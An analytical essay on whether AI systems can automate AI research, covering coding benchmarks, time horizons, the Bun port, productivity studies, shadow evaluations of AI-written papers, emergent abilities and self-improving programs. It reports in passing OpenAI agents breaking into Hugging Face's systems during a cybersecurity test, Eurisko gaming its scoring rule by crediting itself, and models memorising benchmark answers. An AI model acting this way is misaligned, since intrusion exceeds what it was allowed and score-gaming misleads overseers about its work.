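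OpenAI's work on fluids makes it even harder to say what counts as "a machine". The effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to Guardian figures repeated in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. That seems closer to the scale of a very large institute than to that of one mathematician.

Mathematics is also where one would expect machines to pull ahead first. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered it well and their answers can be checked exactly. Lean proofs meet the second condition. These results are strong evidence about one part of the profile, but much weaker evidence about work in which nobody can tell for months whether an idea was good.

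### What an explosion would need

Chalmers's version of the explosion argument requires only an ability that helps a machine build better AI systems, so the argument could still apply to a machine that lacked many other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give 1 of their 100 points to rhythm and another to musical judgement, and a machine that lacked both could still be an excellent AI researcher. They define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as a system that carries out all of AI research without human input, and allow that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

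Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent mathematical models avoid having to measure intelligence. They start with AI that does research as well as a human, then track how much computing it needs for the work. Ord says such a model describes a "labour explosion", a growing number of workers of the same quality. He thinks it may give a lower limit on what could happen, because the workers could also try to make their successors cleverer, but nobody has yet modelled that second process properly.

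An uneven profile therefore doesn't refute the explosion argument, but it doesn't support it either, because the gaps may fall within AI research itself. Research projects last for weeks or months, and a researcher who remembers nothing of last week's failures will repeat them. If written records can make up for the missing memory, the zero in GPT-5's profile hardly matters, but if they can't, it could delay all the other work. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this either, since Alpöge chose the direction throughout.

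A direct test would give AI systems and experienced human researchers the same unsolved problems in AI research, the same chips and the same number of weeks. Each would choose its own experiments. An independent group would then train new models with the resulting methods and measure how much compute the methods saved. The organisers would need to fix the harness beforehand, count the cost of running the AI, and repeat the trial with one copy of the AI and with thousands. They should also report separate results for choosing problems, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Time horizons and coding benchmarks cover only some of these skills. ARC Prize is exploring how its next benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which would be closer to a direct test.

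If a single copy beat every human researcher at equal cost, the crossover would have happened in AI research, the one field that matters to Good's argument. AI research could still accelerate sharply without that crossover if only thousands of copies together could beat a human team. The trial would be slow and expensive, and newer models might replace those tested before the results came in. An AI company could learn something sooner by leaving one part of its research entirely to AI for a few months and seeing whether progress slowed.

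## What does skill at writing and debugging software show?

Until somebody runs a trial like that, most of the evidence about AI's ability to do AI research comes from programming. Chalmers used programming as his example of an ability that could amplify itself, and people who expect an intelligence explosion still mention it more often than any other skill, because AI systems are software. But programming includes very different kinds of work. Fixing a fault that has already been described is much easier than deciding what a large program ought to do, and neither is much like working out why one way of training a network beats another. AI systems now do the easier kinds very well and have so far done badly at the hardest. How much their programming skill shows about their ability to do AI research therefore depends on how much of that research resembles the easier kinds.

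### Repairing known faults

From 2023 until early 2026, the best-known test of AI programming was SWE-bench. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source projects written in Python. Each problem was reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later solved by a programmer. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that whatever worked before still works. The model has to pass them all.

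According to *SWE-bench* (2023), the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests, which left a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9 per cent. Removing flawed problems explains some of the rise, but surely not most of it.

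OpenAI then stopped using the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem and found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of them. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

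That comes to 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, so 80.9 per cent is close to the highest score a model could get through skill alone.

Models could score higher by remembering the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some of them, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, its reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software, which it must have seen in training. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older test "Flawed".

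Models clearly became much better at repairing software between 2023 and 2026, even though the last few points on the scale mean little. But in every problem, a person had already noticed that something was wrong, described it and written a test for the fix, and those steps are often most of the work in research.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Task length is the time a person takes, and the model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

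Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds in 2023 and can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, cites a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. At that rate, a one-hour limit would rise to about three hours and 20 minutes after a year. At the faster pace since 2024, with a doubling about every three months, it would rise to 16 hours.

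METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. It regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. Testers need many tasks around the estimated length. If they had only five, one extra success would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. The best models have now reached the 16-hour limit, so testers can no longer tell clearly from these estimates whether progress is speeding up.

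A 50 per cent success rate is also lower than most employers would accept. The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam reported on the blog Noahpinion in 2026 that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had a horizon of about three hours at 80 per cent success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50 per cent. Someone who needed reliable work could therefore hand over only much shorter tasks than the better-known 50 per cent figure suggests.

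### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most impressive published example of AI doing real software work is the rewriting of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026) estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would need a full year to translate it into Rust. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

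He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. He tested the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. At one stage 64 copies of Claude were working in parallel, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it would fail. The reviewers could not see the writer's reasoning, so they could not be persuaded by it.

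The copies also interfered with each other's work. Two minutes into the full run, one used a command that set aside all the copies' unfinished work, another restored some of it, and a third deleted changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid such commands. For most of the 11 days, he read the output, looked for recurring mistakes and corrected the process that had produced them, rather than fixing the code by hand.

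Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making the company's model look good. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. That confirms that the port works well enough to use, but not that the code has fewer faults than before or will be easy for people to maintain.

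Bun was an ideal project for AI because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Few research projects start with a working version of what they are trying to produce. Bun also had a test suite of about a million checks that worked whichever language Bun was written in. Sumner made the remaining decisions. He chose to move from Zig to Rust and to translate everything at once, and he told Claude to keep the old structure.

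### More code, but not as many more products

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. According to Chan and colleagues, the share at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. They also quote Google as using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code. A company whose AI writes 80 per cent of its code isn't necessarily working five times as fast, because its people write less by hand than before.

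Early experiments on whether AI speeds up programmers gave conflicting results. In several controlled trials, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. But in METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with it. The tools have changed so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a tool can be good at coding tasks and still slow down people who know their project well.

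*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which he measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues have accepted). The company put no limit on its staff's AI use, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be.

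Output did double, but it took ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI grew much faster than output, from almost nothing to about 90 per cent by the end. A developer who used to produce 100 changes in some period would now produce 200, about 180 of them written by AI and 20 by hand.

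He and colleagues also found that each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and that reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that had to be reversed stayed flat, but with more changes overall, the number of reversals rose, and some faults may take longer to show up. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain it caused. Old parts of the company's code hardly benefited. AI companies may do better than this company, because their code is newer and their staff know the tools well.

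*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that AI tools increased coding activity much more than software releases. Tools that completed a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total app use.

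Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still carry out. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low. To see what it implies, take a standard formula with this elasticity and give the two kinds of effort equal weight:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by about 24 per cent. However far A rises, output never gains more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, more help with one part of a job soon adds little to output.

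The same formula would give a very different answer if AI took over the human part as well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers were checking more changes than people were within months of the order to double output. So the estimate describes how people and AI divided the work in the period studied, and it could rise quickly if machines learned to review, plan and release software. An intelligence explosion depends on whether they can learn to do the corresponding parts of AI research.

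### Research engineering

Much of the daily work at an AI company is building, speeding up and repairing the software that trains and tests models. Progress on this software matters more to Good's argument than progress on Bun does, because faster training code directly helps produce the next model.

Anthropic has for some time tested its models by having them speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 the figure had risen to 52 times. This gain doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its largest models 52 times as fast, since its engineers have presumably already made the obvious improvements to the code that trains those.

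OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar exercise. The AI system gets one powerful chip and a program that trains a small language model, and has to get the small model to a set level of accuracy sooner. Its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves. The best human solution saves 72.38 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the exercise doesn't show an ability to design and run training at the largest scale.

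Agents have also beaten people at a problem in *alignment*, the part of AI research that tries to make systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, much as people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, several agents worked on this problem in parallel and found better methods than a human comparison group, which had worked under limits of its own. A program scored every attempt by measuring how well the stronger model performed afterwards, so the agents could try something, check the score and try again.

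Debugging a failed experiment is less tidy, because the cause may lie anywhere in a lot of code and data. The researcher may not even know there is a bug, since a training run with mislabelled data can finish without an error message and give a disappointing result. OpenAI tests this skill with 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took its experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78 per cent), a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the level that OpenAI associates with a "High" rating for self-improvement.

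The nine failures show that OpenAI's researchers as a whole can still do things Astra can't, but not that Astra debugs worse than a typical researcher there. The collection contains only bugs that somebody at OpenAI eventually fixed, so the company's researchers together score 100 per cent by definition. A single researcher who had to tackle all 41 might well fail at several. A model that finds most bugs of this kind quickly would save researchers a lot of time, even if people had to deal with the rest.

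### Two unpublished research questions

In all these tests, somebody had decided beforehand what would count as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody has. They took two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent couldn't look up the answer because it wasn't on the internet, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

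One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resembles the data it is meant to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. It could start other agents to help and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

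The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

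Both papers were nevertheless bad. The graders were confident in rejecting both, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One grader, David Africa, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could exist.

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own, but the agents tested them on datasets that were too small or artificial, got poor results and gave up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days writing a paper about why nothing worked.

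The agents then stuck with these weak projects for far too long. Each had a separate AI reviewer that read its drafts and never recommended acceptance. A researcher who kept getting such reviews might have started again. The agents instead added qualifications and narrowed their claims until the papers were accurate but uninteresting. When they finished, each had used less than half of its budget for running the model.

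Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the software they had used with Claude was at fault. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper. It found more realistic data than Claude had used, but otherwise made much the same mistakes.

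These results warrant caution for several reasons. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will soon produce superintelligence. They also required a paper at the end, which may have led an agent with no good result to write up a bad one. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

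The lack of a human comparison arguably matters less because the complaints were about judgement rather than the amount of work. Still, the original researchers had months and far more computing. An experienced researcher with only six days might also have failed to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, but would probably not have stopped with half the money unspent.

Two projects are also a very small sample. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that an agent would get at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast was right and the two projects were independent, both would fail 49 per cent of the time. The low marks and the agents' records are more informative than the count of failures, because they show how the projects went wrong.

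### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published a chart of how often its models complete real research tasks at the company without help. Naam, who reproduces the chart, reports that the models succeeded only 86 per cent of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that task length was much the same in July 2026 as over the first seven months of the year.

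If a project took ten such steps in a row and any one failure ruined it, a success rate of 86 per cent on each step would give a 22 per cent chance of finishing. Real agents may do better because they can notice a mistake and go back, but a research project has far more than ten steps.

Using a rough conversion from another index, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would have an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks, 16 times the 15-minute figure from inside OpenAI. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a definite way to tell whether the model has succeeded. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in because the request was unclear, the plan has changed or helping is quicker than waiting.

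The lack of improvement by July is also hard to interpret. As models get better, researchers probably give them harder jobs, even among jobs of the same length, so the success rate could stay level while the models became much more useful. The chart is good evidence that people at OpenAI still often have to step in to help their models, but weaker evidence that the models have stopped improving at research.

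### Why quick checks matter so much

The order in which AI has mastered these kinds of work follows from how developers train it. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. If a test takes one minute, a single computer can score 1,440 attempts a day, and developers can run thousands of computers. A team that needs three months to find out whether a research project was worthwhile, and runs its projects one after another, can score only four a year.

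Naam adds that in fields such as chess and formal mathematics, machines can also produce unlimited practice material and be almost certain whether an answer is right. A lot of programming is like this, though working out what the customer wants is not. On this account, we would expect both the successes with Bun and the training code and the failures in the shadow evaluations.

Reviewers' verdicts on research are also unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge some of the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A model trained on such verdicts might learn to please reviewers rather than to make discoveries. For the same reason, an AI-written paper's acceptance at a peer-reviewed workshop proves little, especially since a developer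 can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in.

Learning when to give up is harder still. To know whether an agent was right to abandon an approach, a developer has to know what would have happened if it had carried on. That is nearly impossible to find out with human researchers, but a developer can copy an AI agent at the moment of decision, let one copy continue and have the other start again. This is expensive, but doing it over many short projects could produce a useful training signal. Nobody knows whether what a model learned from short projects would carry over to long ones.

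Developers might also be able to check research quickly by training a model to judge it. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, even though the agents made poor use of them. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could reward agents for satisfying them, and progress might be fast. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work. More encouragingly, Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would work.

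AI research may need less of this judgement than academic research does. A company that wants cheaper training already has a number to improve, the cost, and agents are very good at that kind of task. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is like that. If most of it is, agents could speed up progress a great deal even while they remain unable to write a decent conference paper. But progress may instead depend on occasional new ideas that no existing score would have rewarded, in which case it will still depend on people until machines can find such ideas too.

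### What would show that the last step has been taken

A single brilliant AI-written paper would not be enough evidence, because nobody would know how many failed attempts came before it. A better test would use the design of Kirgis and colleagues on a larger scale, with perhaps 20 unpublished questions from different parts of AI research. If agents had a 30 per cent chance of success on each and the projects were independent, the chance that all 20 would fail would be below 0.1 per cent, so the test would be informative whether some projects succeeded or all of them failed.

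Experienced researchers who had never worked on these questions would need to attempt them too, with the same time and computing power as the agents. The judges should not know which papers came from people. The organisers would have to publish every result, including failures, and record each time a person helped the agents. If the agents' papers were as good as the human ones, and the records showed that the agents had dropped failed approaches and found better ones, that would be strong evidence that the agents could carry out a research project.

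The agents would still have been answering questions that people chose. To test whether agents can choose good questions themselves, a company could give them a budget and a broad area, such as making training cheaper, and let them spend several months investigating whatever they chose. Other teams would then try to use what they found. If those teams adopted the agents' results as often as results from a human group with the same budget, and the agents had picked questions that nobody had suggested, machines would be doing the part of AI research that has so far needed people.

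## Do new abilities arrive unplanned, or only by design?

Sceptics who think that machines gain only the abilities people design into them would not expect machines to take that last step by themselves. People can design an ability directly, as the makers of a pocket calculator do when they program its method of long division. They can also design a training process and see which abilities it produces, or design a measure of success, such as a set of tests, and let a machine search for ways to score well. People designed the training and the scores used to develop today's language models, but they did not design most of the abilities that resulted.

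### Abilities that came with size

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict text, and nobody wrote a procedure for addition into it, yet it could add three-digit numbers. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and adding four- or five-digit numbers required 175 billion.

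Some techniques also worked only in models above a certain size. Prompting Google's LaMDA models to write out their reasoning step by step helped only those with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. These thresholds aren't fixed. Other researchers soon got smaller models of a different type to follow instructions, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the thresholds too.

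One example is a test of whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected the network's architecture or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the suggested redesign.

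The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from cases like this in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, two general methods that could use more computing power, eventually did better. The essay suggests that developers get more from designing a good way to learn than from designing each skill. It doesn't show that design is unnecessary, because people invented both methods and Sutton chose his examples to make a point.

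### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

If abilities really appear without warning, a model could become good at AI research before anyone expected it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a task of L steps counts only when every step is right, then

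chance of success = p^L

For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the model's accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and its success on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. This progress looks steady if you count wrong steps, but looks like almost nothing followed by a leap if you count only perfect results. A small test makes the leap look sharper because it can miss rare successes. If the true success rate is 0.5 per cent, a test of 100 questions has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but it reproduces the shape of the published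 curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues then checked the explanation on real models. When they scored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the sudden jumps turned into steady improvement. With the strict scoring but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. More than 92 per cent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire a skill suddenly, by counting only sets of images that a network had classified without a mistake.

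Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this didn't explain why the scores rose when they did, or help predict the model size at which it would happen.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on two multiple-choice exams during training. The scores stayed flat until the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any small amount. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes on several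 continuous measures at once, but these concern the vocabulary and word lengths of small models' output, not any useful skill. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that real emergence was impossible, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of these abilities contested.

This dispute is about whether abilities arrive suddenly, not whether anyone planned them. Even if GPT-3 learned addition gradually, OpenAI did not design the method the model uses to add. The metric argument therefore gives little support to the view that abilities come only by design, though it does suggest that developers can often predict them.

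For research, the all-or-nothing metric may even be the right one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the question also depends on what counts as mastering a task. A research project with 50 essential steps is worth little if one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A company's agents could therefore go from nearly useless to mostly reliable at such projects over a couple of model generations, with no jump in any underlying skill. Testing single steps would give some warning, if the testers knew which steps mattered.

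### The reasoning habits of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published what looked like a clear case of a machine teaching itself to reason. It took a language model trained only to predict text and used reinforcement learning to train it on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but gave it no worked examples to copy. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

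During training, the model began to write much longer solutions. It went back over earlier steps, found mistakes and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek's researchers attached no reward to any of these behaviors. They called one instance, in which the model stopped and re-evaluated its solution, an "aha moment". The model also mixed languages and wrote solutions that were hard to read, which the researchers hadn't planned either, so the company first collected thousands of readable worked examples for the released version, DeepSeek-R1.

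Later work suggested that the model had taught itself less than it first appeared. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek's original model already produced passages questioning its own answers before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in answer length to a flaw in the training formula, which penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. Yang Yue and colleagues tested other models before and after similar training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the models produce good solutions more often, and added few that they couldn't already produce.

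A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average has a better than 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so in one sense it already has the ability. But somebody has to pick out the right solution. Where no automatic check exists, as in much of research, raising the success rate from one in 50 to four in five turns a model of little practical use into a useful one.

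An earlier origin doesn't mean that people designed the habit. The original model probably picked it up from the many people who have written "wait, that can't be right" on the internet, without knowing they were training a machine. DeepSeek designed the reward that strengthened the habit.

### Grown, with a lot of gardening

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known statement of this view in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He wrote that "AI is grown more than designed", because it comes from repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. He described OpenAI's largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the finished network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but nobody can fully describe how the whole network works.

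The Huxiu opinion piece *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us") accuses Pachocki of shifting responsibility. It argues that people choose the data, the optimiser and the loss function (the formula that defines an error), and can switch the training off. It adds that failing to explain a system is not the same as failing to control it.

This correction to the word "grown" is fair, and Pachocki's essay gives it some support. He says current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others, and that OpenAI spends a lot of time deciding which skills to advance. For example, OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research, but it prioritizes automating AI research, particularly research on alignment. So a company can steer its models towards some abilities without knowing how the network will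 produce them.

But choosing the inputs doesn't give a developer full control of the result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built both the training and the test but had not planned the break-in. According to Pachocki, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

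A lot of human work also goes into teaching models particular skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build training environments for tasks such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If models picked up every office skill simply by getting larger, AI companies would have little reason to pay for these environments. Patel argues that a model that learned much as humans do wouldn't need them.

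The same question affects how far an explosion could spread. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" ability, at improving AI on research benchmarks, from "broad" ability, at economically valuable work, and accept that the first might improve quickly without the second. People might then have to collect practice data for one occupation after another. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that this would require millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

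### Two inventions and better data

Another way to test the importance of design is to trace the sources of efficiency in modern training. By an earlier estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small networks, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all those tested together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

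Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they could reconstruct to two larger changes. The first replaced LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece after another, with the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. At the computing budgets of 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the first change, 3.7 to the second and 2.6 to everything else, or about 3,360 in total. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to compare their contributions. By this measure, the Transformer supplied 72 per cent of the progress, and the two changes together supplied 88 per cent.

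A handful of people thought of the Transformer, but its advantage depends on scale as well as design. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 budgets and several hundred times as efficient at 2023 budgets. Developers got most of that increase by spending more on compute. The Transformer's inventors also designed it to process language, not to write software or prove theorems.

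The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the data. They also leave a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained. Better data may explain some of that gap. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and J. Han trained small models with every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most software progress might come from data quality, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few methods that help at large scale.

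Patel and Han warn that small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. They also think their test undervalues model design, which contributed mainly by making huge training runs possible. Without methods that keep the calculations stable, a larger network may fail to train. This qualifies the argument about size, because a company can't get a larger model just by buying more chips.

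Data work is design in the ordinary sense that people decide what to collect and what to throw away. But machines already do some of it. The best dataset that Patel and Han tested came from a filter trained to predict which text would improve a model. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by trial and error, training a model on each version of the data and comparing the results. Inventing a successor to the Transformer may be much harder to automate.

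### Programs that improve programs

For more than 40 years, people have been building systems that search for better programs, and the results show fairly clearly which parts people still had to supply.

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, worked with rules of thumb and could change those rules, because it stored them in the same form as everything else. Lenat supplied the first rules, the language in which Eurisko expressed them and a system for scoring their worth. In 1981 and 1982 he used it to design fleets for a national tournament of a space-battle game, and he won both times. Eurisko found odd but legal fleets that human players had overlooked. Lenat checked its results as it ran and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

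Eurisko's attempts to improve its own rules went less well. One rule gained a high score, which was supposed to measure usefulness, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable new rules. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later explained another difficulty. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had invented mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. This worked because the programming language was so close to mathematics that many of the changes meant something. Rules of thumb took much longer pieces of code, and a random change to one usually produced nonsense. Lenat gave Eurisko a better language for them, but in time he concluded that such programs lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and he spent most of the rest of his career entering that knowledge by hand.

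Language models removed much of this difficulty, because they are trained on a great deal of code and can suggest sensible changes. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, people supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write a second program that scores each version. Gemini models suggest changes, and the system builds on the promising versions in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known general method, from 1969, took 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

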